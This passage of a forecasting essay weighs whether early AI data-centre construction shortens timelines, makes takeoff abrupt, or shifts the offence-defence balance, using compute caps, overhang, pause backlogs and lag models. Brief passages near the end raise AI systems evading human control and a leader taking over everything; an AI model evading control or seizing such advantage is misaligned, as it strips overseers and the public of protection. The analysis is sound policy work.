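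| A 60–90 day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| A 15% cap on compute for capabilities R&D | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

The 14-day figures assume that the rule applies throughout takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait applies from January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these medians come from wide distributions.

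The cap in the last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In its example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. Cutting the 64% to 15% would leave capabilities research with less than a quarter of its previous compute, without reducing the number of chips the company owns. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period come more in the long term.

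The model's developers have also simulated a tenfold cut in all R&D compute at the start of takeoff. Takeoff became about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold because researchers keep finding better algorithms, which let each remaining chip do more.

The equations of Whitfill and colleagues allow a similar comparison for increases in compute. At a seven-month doubling time, a developer that doubles only its training compute gains about three months of progress. Doubling only its experiment compute also gains about three months, but not until the experiments lead to improvements. Doubling both gains about six months.

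In these equations, doubling the compute that serves customers doesn't make dangerous capabilities arrive any sooner. In practice it brings them somewhat closer, because developers train on some of what their models produce for customers and use the revenue to build the next data centre. Developers can also move chips from serving customers to running experiments without building anything. A site that opens to serve customers may therefore run experiments later, so a company's stated purpose for it is only weak evidence of its effect on frontier capabilities.

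### When AI does the research

The main objection to all of these estimates is that AI researchers could make progress depend less on compute. In the extreme case, which forecasters call a software-only singularity, AI improves its own software so effectively that progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Neither stopping construction nor adding to it would then much change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

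The best evidence that AI has started to matter in this way comes from Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model had implied less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. So the model has also underestimated the pace of progress in 2026.

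Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than more compute, must be a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also covers only one company. Still, METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and the acceleration is consistent with the horizon's shorter doubling time.

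A singularity would take more than a 1.7-fold speedup, and the version of the Whitfill equations that includes labour gives a rough idea of what would be needed. Let α be labour's share in research, with experiment compute making up the rest. Suppose AI does all the labour and gets better at it exactly as fast as algorithms improve. With the number of chips fixed, progress then accelerates only if α × λ/β is greater than 1. The Whitfill values are 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which give a product of 0.64, so each round of improvement brings a smaller proportional gain than the last and progress slows. But those values describe human researchers at one company. If λ/β were 1.5, the product would just pass 1, and the available data are too poor to exclude that.

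The AI Futures Model has a firmer limit on coding. Adding coding labour can make research at most 15 times as productive, because programmers end up waiting for experiments to finish. Better judgment about which experiments to run can get around this limit. With Lifland's original settings, the model gave a 38% chance that improvements in this judgment alone would be enough for a singularity.

If there is no singularity, AI researchers could make compute more important because, unlike human researchers, they run on chips. A company with twice the compute can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. If AI labour in the equations above rises with compute as well as with better algorithms, algorithms improve about 2.6 times as fast as compute grows, compared with 0.95 times in the simple version. Automated research therefore raises both the chance that building more compute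 has a very small effect on timelines and the chance that it has a very large one.

### From slower growth to extra building

The Whitfill equations, when applied to extra building, imply that a lasting 10% increase in frontier developers' R&D compute lengthens the time horizon by about 9%. At the old doubling time of seven months, each later milestone then arrives about 26 days sooner. At the new doubling time of 3.6 months, it arrives about 13 days sooner, because developers would have made the same gain in less time anyway. A lasting doubling of R&D compute brings the milestones forward by about six months at the old pace and three at the new one.

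These numbers are more likely to be too high than too low if AI doesn't yet do much of the research. They depend on developers having enough data, staff and ideas to use extra compute as well as they used the last batch. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests that returns diminish, in which case adding compute speeds up capabilities by less than removing the same amount would delay them. Only about half of the gain arrives with the bigger training run, and the rest comes later, from better algorithms.

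Most proposals to build early also don't increase compute permanently. Suppose a company opens a site in 2028 that it would otherwise have opened in 2029. It has more compute for one year, and then the same amount it would have had anyway. It keeps the discoveries from the extra year of experiments, but a capability that would otherwise arrive in 2032 will come only slightly sooner. The effect is largest for capabilities that arrive during the extra year or soon after.

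A typical American data centre opens two years after it is approved. If AI can fully automate AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, a data centre approved today will open too late to bring that date forward. Installing chips in nearly finished buildings could still bring it forward, as could moving existing chips from serving customers to running experiments.

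## Whether building early makes the later transition gradual or abrupt

A shorter timeline might be acceptable if it came with a longer takeoff. If takeoff lasted several years, researchers could study each new system, and defenders could prepare for it, before the next one arrived; hardly anyone could do either if it lasted a few weeks. Some supporters of early building believe it lengthens takeoff, while critics believe it makes takeoff faster as well as earlier. Both sides appeal to compute overhang, but they often mean different things by it.

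### Three kinds of overhang

A compute overhang is existing compute that developers could quickly turn to AI, which could make capability jump. People also use the phrase more loosely, for growth that only a lack of money or permission is holding back, so it helps to give the main versions separate names.

| Name | What is waiting | Effect of building early |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Chips, for a better algorithm | Increases it |
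| Spending room | Money and factories, for a good enough reason to use them | Reduces it |
| Pause backlog | Chips and methods, for a rule against bigger training runs to end | Increases it if construction continues during the pause |

*Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, combines all of these. It measures overhang as the factor by which the leading developers could quickly enlarge their training runs.

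Chips already in use can form part of a hardware overhang, because their owners have a reason to switch them to a new system if it earns more than their current work. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. In principle, they could more than double their compute without anyone making another chip.

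Much of AI's growth so far has come from using chip-making capacity that already existed. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI designs. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. By May 2026 demand was growing faster than supply, and the rent for four-year-old H100 chips had begun to rise sharply. A forecast cited by Second Thoughts has AI using most of the world's memory-chip production this year and 69% next year. AI can't keep growing for long by taking factory capacity away from phones and laptops.

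### Altman's case for short timelines

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the company's strategy in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman thought that the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. He also thought that a short timeline made a slow takeoff more likely, because, as OpenAI published it, there would be "less of a compute overhang". He gave this part of the argument only a sentence, but it seems to need four premises:

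1. A slower takeoff is safer, because people have more time to experiment with advanced systems and adapt to them.
2. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone has built AGI.
3. If AGI arrives early, its developers have few spare chips with which to scale it up, so they have to wait for more.
4. The time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it.

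The fourth premise is that the time gained during takeoff is worth more than the preparation time lost before it. Suppose a short timeline removes three years of preparation but stretches takeoff from one year to two. This is worthwhile only if the extra year during takeoff is worth more than the three years before it. That could be true, since safety researchers could study the dangerous systems directly and legislators often wait for a visible problem before acting. But some work, such as replacing old equipment in hospitals, takes about as long in either period.

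Altman also expected coordination to be easier on a short timeline. He thought it was fortunate that AGI seemed to need huge amounts of compute, because the world would then know who was working on it. The same essay suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. His strategy therefore wasn't to build as fast as possible at every stage.

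Scott Alexander reconstructed a fuller version of the argument in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). If researchers find the easy improvements to algorithms early, compute becomes the limiting resource, and compute grows slowly and conspicuously. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion for bigger ones. If researchers don't find the easy improvements, a moderately superhuman AI could find them itself and become far more capable without anyone noticing.

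This version supports doing more research on algorithms early but gives no reason to build more chips. Alexander doubted it. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, told him they already had enough work to do on existing models. He also pointed out that a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would wait for people to adjust to each model before releasing the next.

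In *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader was puzzled by the claim that short timelines mean less overhang, because developers could still greatly increase their spending over the next few years and so would have plenty of room to scale up an AGI that came very soon. Another reader replied that Altman probably had cheaper hardware in mind, since after a ten-year delay AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. They could both be right, because an early AGI would arrive with a smaller hardware overhang but more room to increase spending.

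### Lovely's objection

A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024), argued that the plan contradicted the essay. If a shortage of compute slows takeoff, a much larger supply of chips speeds it up and also shortens the timeline. Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise the full sum, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's worldwide spending on chip-making equipment.

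Several people agreed in the replies to Lovely's post. One quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the chip plan invalidated OpenAI's whole justification for its strategy. Altman's defenders mostly explained why he might want faster AI in any case, which doesn't show that the overhang argument still holds. One said that someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably accept some risk to get the benefits sooner. Another suggested that chips its rivals couldn't get would give OpenAI a lead, and so more control at the critical moment, but a sceptic answered that Altman seemed to want more factories for everyone.

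A better defence of Altman's argument distinguishes chips that are used as they are made from chips that accumulate. If developers use every new chip immediately, they see what each increase in scale does before the next batch arrives. They get no such warning from chips that sit unused, or that spread into millions of devices before anyone knows how to build AGI. Whether this distinction is enough to support Altman's argument depends on how capability changes with extra compute.

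### One unit of compute or ten

Suppose researchers discover an algorithm that makes AI as good as a human AI researcher, and that one copy needs eight chips. That number is plausible, since a reader's comment under AI Impacts' post estimated that GPT-4 trained on about 10,000 chips but could run on about eight. By that estimate, the training cluster alone could have run about 1,250 copies.

If one unit of compute is eight million chips, a world with one unit can run at most a million copies of the new researcher, and a world with ten units can run at most ten million. If the company that made the discovery controls a tenth of the chips, it starts with 100,000 copies in the one-unit world and a million in the ten-unit world.

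The small world can then expand faster. Its factories still make chips for phones and games, and investors now have an excellent reason to pay for a switch. The large world has already switched. Suppose compute grows tenfold over the next year in the small world and 1.5-fold in the large one:

| | One-unit world | Ten-unit world |
|---|---|---|
| Most copies on the first day | 1 million | 10 million |
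| Most copies after a year | 10 million | 15 million |
| Time needed to reach 10 million copies | 1 year | None |

After the breakthrough, the number of copies rises more steeply in the small world. But the small world has fewer copies than the large one throughout the first year, and people there have that year to prepare for ten million copies. If its compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, they would have two and a half years. Copies also do research, so software improves faster in the large world. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold difference in research compute changed the speed of takeoff about sixfold, though that gap would narrow as the small world's compute grew.

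The large world's advantage is smaller if it has used its extra compute to train a bigger model. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that a developer who uses 100 times as much compute for training makes the model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute to run, so the training computer can run only ten times as many copies. By the same rule, a world with ten times the compute runs only about three times as many copies.

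So far the example favours Lovely, but it assumes that the new ability arrives in one step. If capability rises smoothly with compute, the large world has already run huge numbers of slightly weaker systems for years, and people have seen what they can do. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute brings one new level of capability. A world that builds steadily, at 2.5-fold a year, has two and a half years at each level, compared with one year for a world that holds back and then expands tenfold in a year. If capability rises this way, Altman's preference for gradual change supports building early.

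Altman's comparison also involves different dates. He is right that an earlier breakthrough finds fewer chips in the world if better research brought it forward. If extra chips brought it forward, the result is different. Suppose the breakthrough happens once effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*, reaches a fixed level. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, when compute grows at a steady rate *g* and developers keep splitting it in the same way,

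$$A^{\beta} \propto \frac{C^{\lambda}}{g}$$

A world that builds faster has worse algorithms at any given amount of compute, because researchers have had less time to improve them. It therefore needs more chips to reach the breakthrough. Faster building brings the breakthrough forward and also leaves more compute in the world when it arrives, which is the opposite of what Altman's argument requires.

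*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* comes to a similar conclusion. In this model, takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, so developers who get there by spending more leave more software improvements undiscovered. Automated researchers can then make those improvements quickly, and the larger training computer runs more copies of them. When developers used up their room for further spending three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Without the extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. The absolute numbers are not forecasts, and the post, which took 33 hours, warns that it could be wrong in important ways.

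### What happens after a pause

Overhang is a common argument against pausing AI. If developers stopped training bigger models for five years while chips kept improving, the argument goes, they would catch up rapidly once the pause ended, so continuing steadily would have been safer.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A case counted only if an outside event stopped a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed.

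The closest match was the land speed record. It made no significant progress from 1939, when the Second World War drew industry away, until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend, and then stalled again. Few people had put much money into the record, which may be why nobody tried a jet engine sooner.

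Other candidates fit less well. Progress in optical fibre paused and then caught up, but the cause was technical, because the next generation needed three changes at once. Prohibition stopped legal alcohol production in the United States from 1920 to 1933, and Americans drank less afterwards than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would bring construction costs back to their 1960s level, but they don't expect it to bring them down to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

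AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed a year later under strict guidelines. Investors and talented people also leave a field that looks blocked. And if AI is a main source of demand for advanced chips, a pause in AI should slow progress in chips as well.

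A reader of AI Impacts replied that AI could be an exception, because its bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, another reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as an example of catch-up, since the United States built 141 aircraft carriers after them. AI Impacts found that the tonnage data were unreliable and that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. The study doesn't settle comparisons like this one, because it doesn't report how many of its technologies had ever been stopped by an outside event. It makes a full catch-up look unlikely but can't rule one out for AI.

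*Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, developers return to the level they would have reached without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind permanently. The real outcome would probably fall between the two, because developers learn from each training run how to do the next one, and they would also lose revenue, staff and data during a pause. The transition would be more abrupt if a court struck down the rule overnight than if a government raised the limit a little at a time.

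Even if a backlog is real, it does harm only if developers use it up quickly. Suppose takeoff would have lasted a year without a pause. If developers need 18 months after the pause to buy chips, hire people and learn to train at the new scale, safety researchers may lose no time with the most advanced systems, and they also gain the length of the pause. But if the chips are already running and only a training limit holds developers back, they could start a far larger run within weeks of the limit being lifted.

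Building later, the usual alternative to building early, doesn't create the same backlog, because a company without a data centre needs a year or two to construct one even if every restriction disappears. Extra construction would therefore worsen the situation that critics of a pause on training worry about.

### Software that outruns the chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the case for racing ahead in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needs a large part of the world's compute might be just clever enough to find far better algorithms, and soon afterwards the same chips could run a thousand AIs that think much faster than people. A shortage of chips at the start would then give people very little extra time.

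AI could become much more efficient. A person runs on about 100 watts, so the 1,246 megawatts of computing hardware at Colossus 2 could power more than 12 million human bodies. This comparison doesn't show how quickly AI could achieve those efficiency gains. If researchers still have to test each new algorithm in large experiments, scarce chips would continue to slow them down.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a steady series of smarter systems would not solve the main problem, which is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want. If they are right, Altman's first premise is much weaker, because a slower takeoff would give people more time but they may not know how to use it. And if training needs far more chips than running the finished model, developers could use those chips to run many copies of it when training ends. They would have a hardware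 overhang even if every chip had been in use until then.

### When early building smooths takeoff

Early building is most likely to make takeoff more gradual when capability rises steadily with compute and the alternative is a sudden expansion later. This is more likely still if developers then run into limits on power and chip production that take years to ease. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, early investment doesn't change the speed of takeoff if spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, but it does give people longer to study advanced models.

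According to a comment on that model, the room to increase spending isn't fixed, because the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing. Developers who use a larger share of existing chips for their biggest training runs now will have less room for a jump later. Someone could accept this as a reason to use existing chips sooner and still oppose new construction.

Building early makes the later transition more abrupt if a new algorithm could suddenly make a large stock of chips much more useful, or if AI starts to automate research before spending on compute has reached its limit. As of late 2026, the second condition looks likely. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027, but Second Thoughts describes the conventional view as being that AI will not use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing until about 2030. Empty data centres that already have power would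 add to the risk of an abrupt transition.

Altman now expects a faster takeoff than he once did, which he called "stressful and anxiety-inducing" in an interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* (2026). He was talking about how much AI already speeds up OpenAI's own research, so his remark doesn't directly test the overhang argument. But it suggests that the shorter timeline has not brought the slow takeoff he hoped for.

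A data centre that opens after takeoff has begun is too late to affect the start of takeoff, but its extra chips will probably make the rest of it faster.

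## When faster progress favours defence

Extra chips speed up attackers and defenders alike, but faster progress can still change which side is ahead if one side always gets new technology first. A six-month head start gives little advantage when technology barely changes in that time, so its value grows as progress speeds up. If careful organisations have this head start, faster progress could favour defence even though nobody has directed it towards defence.

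### Speeding up everything, or only protection

A general compute buildout speeds up all AI work, not only defence. The owners of the chips and their customers decide what the chips are used for, and nobody has to show that the work is protective.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom recommended a more selective approach, differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He doubted that governments could completely stop a profitable technology, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, for example, he favoured more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. He wanted defences to be in use before many independent powers could attack.

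By this standard, a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral. Bostrom made an exception for developments by responsible countries, because they increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. If a general buildout improves security at all, it probably does so by increasing that lead. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, partly because it could help people build defences against other technologies sooner. So differential technological development doesn't automatically count against faster AI.

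Vitalik Buterin's version, defensive acceleration or d/acc, requires that protective technology not concentrate power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) contrasts it with three other approaches. Undirected acceleration has no answer if attack turns out to be easier than defence. Centralised protection is risky because the central authority is often the source of the danger. Slowing everything down gives up large benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead. The technologies he favours include air filters, open-source vaccines and cheap tests for airborne viruses. A gigawatt data centre that one company owns and uses as it likes is neither decentralised nor specifically defensive.

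Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration (d/acc), also accepts that it may be too slow. The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said that half a century would be enough to build the defensive technologies he favours, but that AI may leave only a few years. In that case, someone also has to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin would try legal liability first. If that seemed too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute temporarily in an emergency, whereas a buildout would increase it.

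### The lag model

The best argument that general acceleration favours defence comes from outside AI. Clancy (2024) asked whether faster science is still desirable if it also helps terrorists engineer viruses, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. He observed that new technologies usually start out expensive. The atomic bomb project employed about one in a thousand American workers at its peak, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so the groups that do tend to be small. Large organisations, which are mostly defenders in this argument, therefore get new capabilities first.

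Suppose there are $A_0$ capabilities at the start and the number grows by a proportion *g* each year. Large organisations can use each one immediately, so after *t* years they have

$$A_t=(1+g)^tA_0$$

Small groups get the same capabilities *T* years later:

$$a_t=(1+g)^{t-T}A_0$$

*T* is the access lag, the time between a capability first existing at a leading developer and its becoming available to almost anyone. Let *s* be the share of capabilities that help defence and *o* the share that help attack. If large organisations do the defending and small groups do the attacking, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

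$$\frac{sA_t}{oa_t}=\frac{s}{o}(1+g)^T$$

The date *t* cancels out, leaving the balance of the technology, *s/o*, multiplied by the defenders' lead, $(1+g)^T$. Faster growth increases this lead whenever there is any lag, even if science produces far more offensive capabilities than defensive ones. In that case, the ratio rises but may still favour offence.

Clancy also considered the possibility that AI gives small groups a fraction *x* of the newest capabilities immediately. They then have $a_t+x(A_t-a_t)$, which is the same as $(1-x)a_t+xA_t$. Dividing $A_t$ by this gives the new lead:

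$$\text{lead}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-x}{(1+g)^T}+x}$$

This equals the original lead when *x* is 0. The lead is 1, meaning no lead, when *x* is 1, because small groups then have everything.

Suppose the lag is half a year and AI capability multiplies by 4 a year. The lead is the square root of 4, which is 2. If progress speeds up to a factor of 8 a year, the lead rises to about 2.8. Immediate access to 30% of new capabilities removes much of this gain:

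| Growth in capability | Lead if small groups wait for everything | Lead if they get 30% at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 times a year | 2.8 | 1.8 |

With *x* at 30%, the lead cannot exceed 3.3, however fast progress is, because the attackers' immediate share grows as fast as everything else. The growth factors are only illustrations, since there is no agreed way to count AI capabilities.

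Clancy didn't apply the model to AI developers. He chose to study biology partly because academic institutions still make most of its fundamental advances, whereas a few large laboratories drive AI. He also found that the benefit to defence was probably too small to matter much. He assumed, as a rough estimate, that an extra year of science would cut the yearly death rate from engineered pathogens by 0.26%. Even with the more pessimistic of his two sets of forecasts, this made the extra science only about 6% more valuable.

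The result was worse for human extinction. Faster science brings the dangerous period forward by a year, and Clancy calculated that the yearly risk would have to fall by about 2%, nearly eight times the reduction he assumed, to make up for the extra exposure. The lag model may therefore be right about the direction of the effect, but the earlier date may matter more.

### A bigger lead in the same six months

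In the lag model, faster AI progress doesn't give defenders more time. Attackers get a flaw-finding capability six months after the leading developer does, whether AI improves fourfold or eightfold a year. If hospitals need nine months to install the patches, they are three months late in both cases. Better tools wouldn't speed up the installation much.

Hospitals also have to respond more often when capability grows faster. Capability doubles every six months if it grows fourfold a year, and every four months if it grows eightfold. If each doubling creates a new kind of attack, hospital staff face three new kinds a year instead of two.

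The lead also stays wider only while progress stays faster. Suppose a site opens a year early, so capability grows eightfold in the first year but only twofold in the second, ending where steady fourfold growth would have taken it. With a six-month lag, the lead is 2.8 at the end of the first year but only 1.4 at the end of the second, compared with 2 under steady growth. Developers would keep some of what they discovered in the extra year, so the real fall would probably be smaller. Still, an early site could leave defenders with a smaller lead later.

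Clancy discusses another way speed could help, which he calls racing to safety. Suppose engineered pandemics become possible at one level of capability, and good defences against them need 64 times that level. The dangerous period lasts three years if capability grows fourfold a year, and two years if it grows eightfold. A one-off jump of a year's progress doesn't shorten this period, because it brings the start and end forward equally.

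Some evidence suggests that science can end such a dangerous period. Roughly one in 20 to 25 scientific papers published in 2020 concerned Covid-19, a disease that almost nobody had studied the year before. In Clancy's estimates from a forecasting tournament, subject experts also expected the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of people to fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% later in the century. The superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term predictions, expected almost no fall. Neither group's numbers show how much of the decline would come from science. Faster research also shortens the danger only if new capabilities are what end it. If the danger ends when builders have fitted air filters in most schools and offices, faster research brings its start forward more than its end.

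### What cheaper compute does to the lag

Clancy's result depends on the access lag staying the same when progress speeds up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a reason to expect the lag to shrink. They study compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training. Training an AI to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

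Better chips and better algorithms both lowered the cost. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and researchers halved the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, reasonably close to the actual 200-fold fall.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of improving efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets more performance for the same money. Suppose a leading developer spends $160 million on a model and a small group spends $1 million. If efficiency improves 160-fold in four years, the group can then match the leader's original model for $1 million. But if the leader keeps spending $160 million, it still has 160 times the group's effective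 compute.

If efficiency improves twice as fast, the group matches the original model after two years instead of four. The leader's advantage is still 160-fold, because in this version both sides get each improvement at the same time. The leader can widen its lead only by spending more than before or by keeping improvements secret. Pilz and colleagues think leading developers have done both.

The effect of extra chips therefore depends on who gets them. If a careful developer uses a new site and keeps its methods secret, the site increases that developer's lead. If a glut of chips makes computing cheap for everyone, the main result may be a shorter lag. In the lag model, a small reduction in the lag cancels the gain from faster progress. When growth rises from fourfold to eightfold a year, the lead falls back to 2 if the lag shrinks from six months to four, or if it stays at six months but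 attackers get about 23% of new capabilities immediately.

Most attackers don't train their own models. They can use one that a developer has published or that spies have stolen. The lag then depends less on the price of computing than on which models developers publish and how well they secure the others. A release or theft could cut the lag to almost nothing overnight.

A lead is also worth less once a task has reached its performance ceiling. Software has recognised over 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a far more expensive model has hardly any advantage at that task. Similarly, if a cheap model can already write a perfectly convincing email to trick an employee into giving away a password, defenders gain little from a model that could write a better one, and need a way to make the stolen password useless.

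### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their examples is the search for zero-days, software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*. If they search independently, the expected number that only the attacker finds is

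$$E[S]=\min\{N,A\}\times\frac{N-\min\{N,D\}}{N}$$

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defender has missed. The minimum signs only cap the number each side finds at the total number of flaws.

If a program has 100 flaws and each side can find 10, the attacker ends up with 9 that the defender doesn't know about. If each side can find 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, because more investment favours offence at first and defence later. The two sides rarely find the same flaws when few people are searching, but once the defender has found nearly all of them, an attacker has little left to use.

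Harm can therefore increase even as the defender's lead grows. Suppose the defender finds 10 of the 100 flaws and the attacker finds 5, so the lead is a ratio of 2. The attacker then has 4.5 usable flaws on average. If faster progress raises the defender's total to 28 and the attacker's to 10, the lead grows to 2.8, as the lag model predicts, but the attacker has 7.2 usable flaws. If progress continues until the defender can find all 100, the attacker has none. So whether extra compute helps depends partly on how close defenders already are to finding every flaw.

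The simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers create new ones. They are uncertain about the short run, because more searching favours the attacker at first, but automated tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which favours the defender. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, although an attacker can still use it on any unpatched machine.

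Defence eventually wins in only some kinds of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling. The attacker must be able to find a gap at some lower level of investment, and the defender must be able to cover every possible route of attack at a high enough level. Full cover of a route must stop nearly all attacks along it, and an attack that fails along every route must fail overall.

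Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every route. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target, and a ship fires two at each of ten incoming missiles, 2.5 missiles get through on average. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, the ratio is the same but 25 get through, which puts the ship in much more danger. The ship can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

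### When one attack is enough

A ratio of capabilities describes the average contest, but for some threats a single successful attack matters more than the average outcome. Suppose attackers make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If better defences halve the chance per attempt but cheaper AI triples the number of attempts, the total chance rises to about 78%.

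Biology may be like this. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, summarises research by RAND that found five differences between attackers and defenders, four of which favour attackers. One is that attackers can keep trying until someone stops them, while defenders against a pandemic can't fail even once. Moulange concludes that tools which help both sides equally aren't enough in a field that already favours attack. His example is AI that designs new proteins, which can help people develop either treatments or more harmful pathogens.

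Clancy and Moulange can both be right. Faster progress could strengthen defenders relative to attackers, as Clancy argues, and still leave them too weak to stop every attack. Moulange adds that somebody has to check that vaccine developers need a new tool, that it works better than what they already use, and that they can fit it into their work before it protects anyone. A lead in capability offers little protection if the people responsible for defence don't have the leader's models.

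### When the leader is the danger

The lag model assumes that the organisations in front are the careful ones. If the leader's own system is the danger, the same equations give the opposite result. The threat has the newest capabilities, $A_t$, while everyone else defends with the older ones, $a_t$. The defenders' relative strength is then

$$\frac{sa_t}{oA_t}=\frac{s}{o}\times\frac{1}{(1+g)^T}$$

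With a six-month lag, the last factor is 0.5 at fourfold growth and about 0.35 at eightfold. Faster progress now makes the defenders weaker.

Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, including an AI's ability to evade human control. Being first is useful if the developer notices the capability in time and warns others. If it doesn't notice, its lead leaves everyone else without an equally capable system to respond with.

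People could misuse a lead as well. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he also discussed a scenario in which whoever makes a sudden leap first goes on to make all the next discoveries and take over everything. If faster progress widens the leader's advantage, everyone else's safety depends more on who the leader is.

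### Whether defence can work in every domain

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology usually tips the balance between attack and defence. If he is right, people may be wrong to expect AI to favour attackers, but history also gives little reason to expect it to favour defenders. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects to his use of a graph of deaths in conflict, because such deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear missiles, for example, are very hard to stop, yet they have killed nobody in war since 1945, largely because governments fear retaliation.

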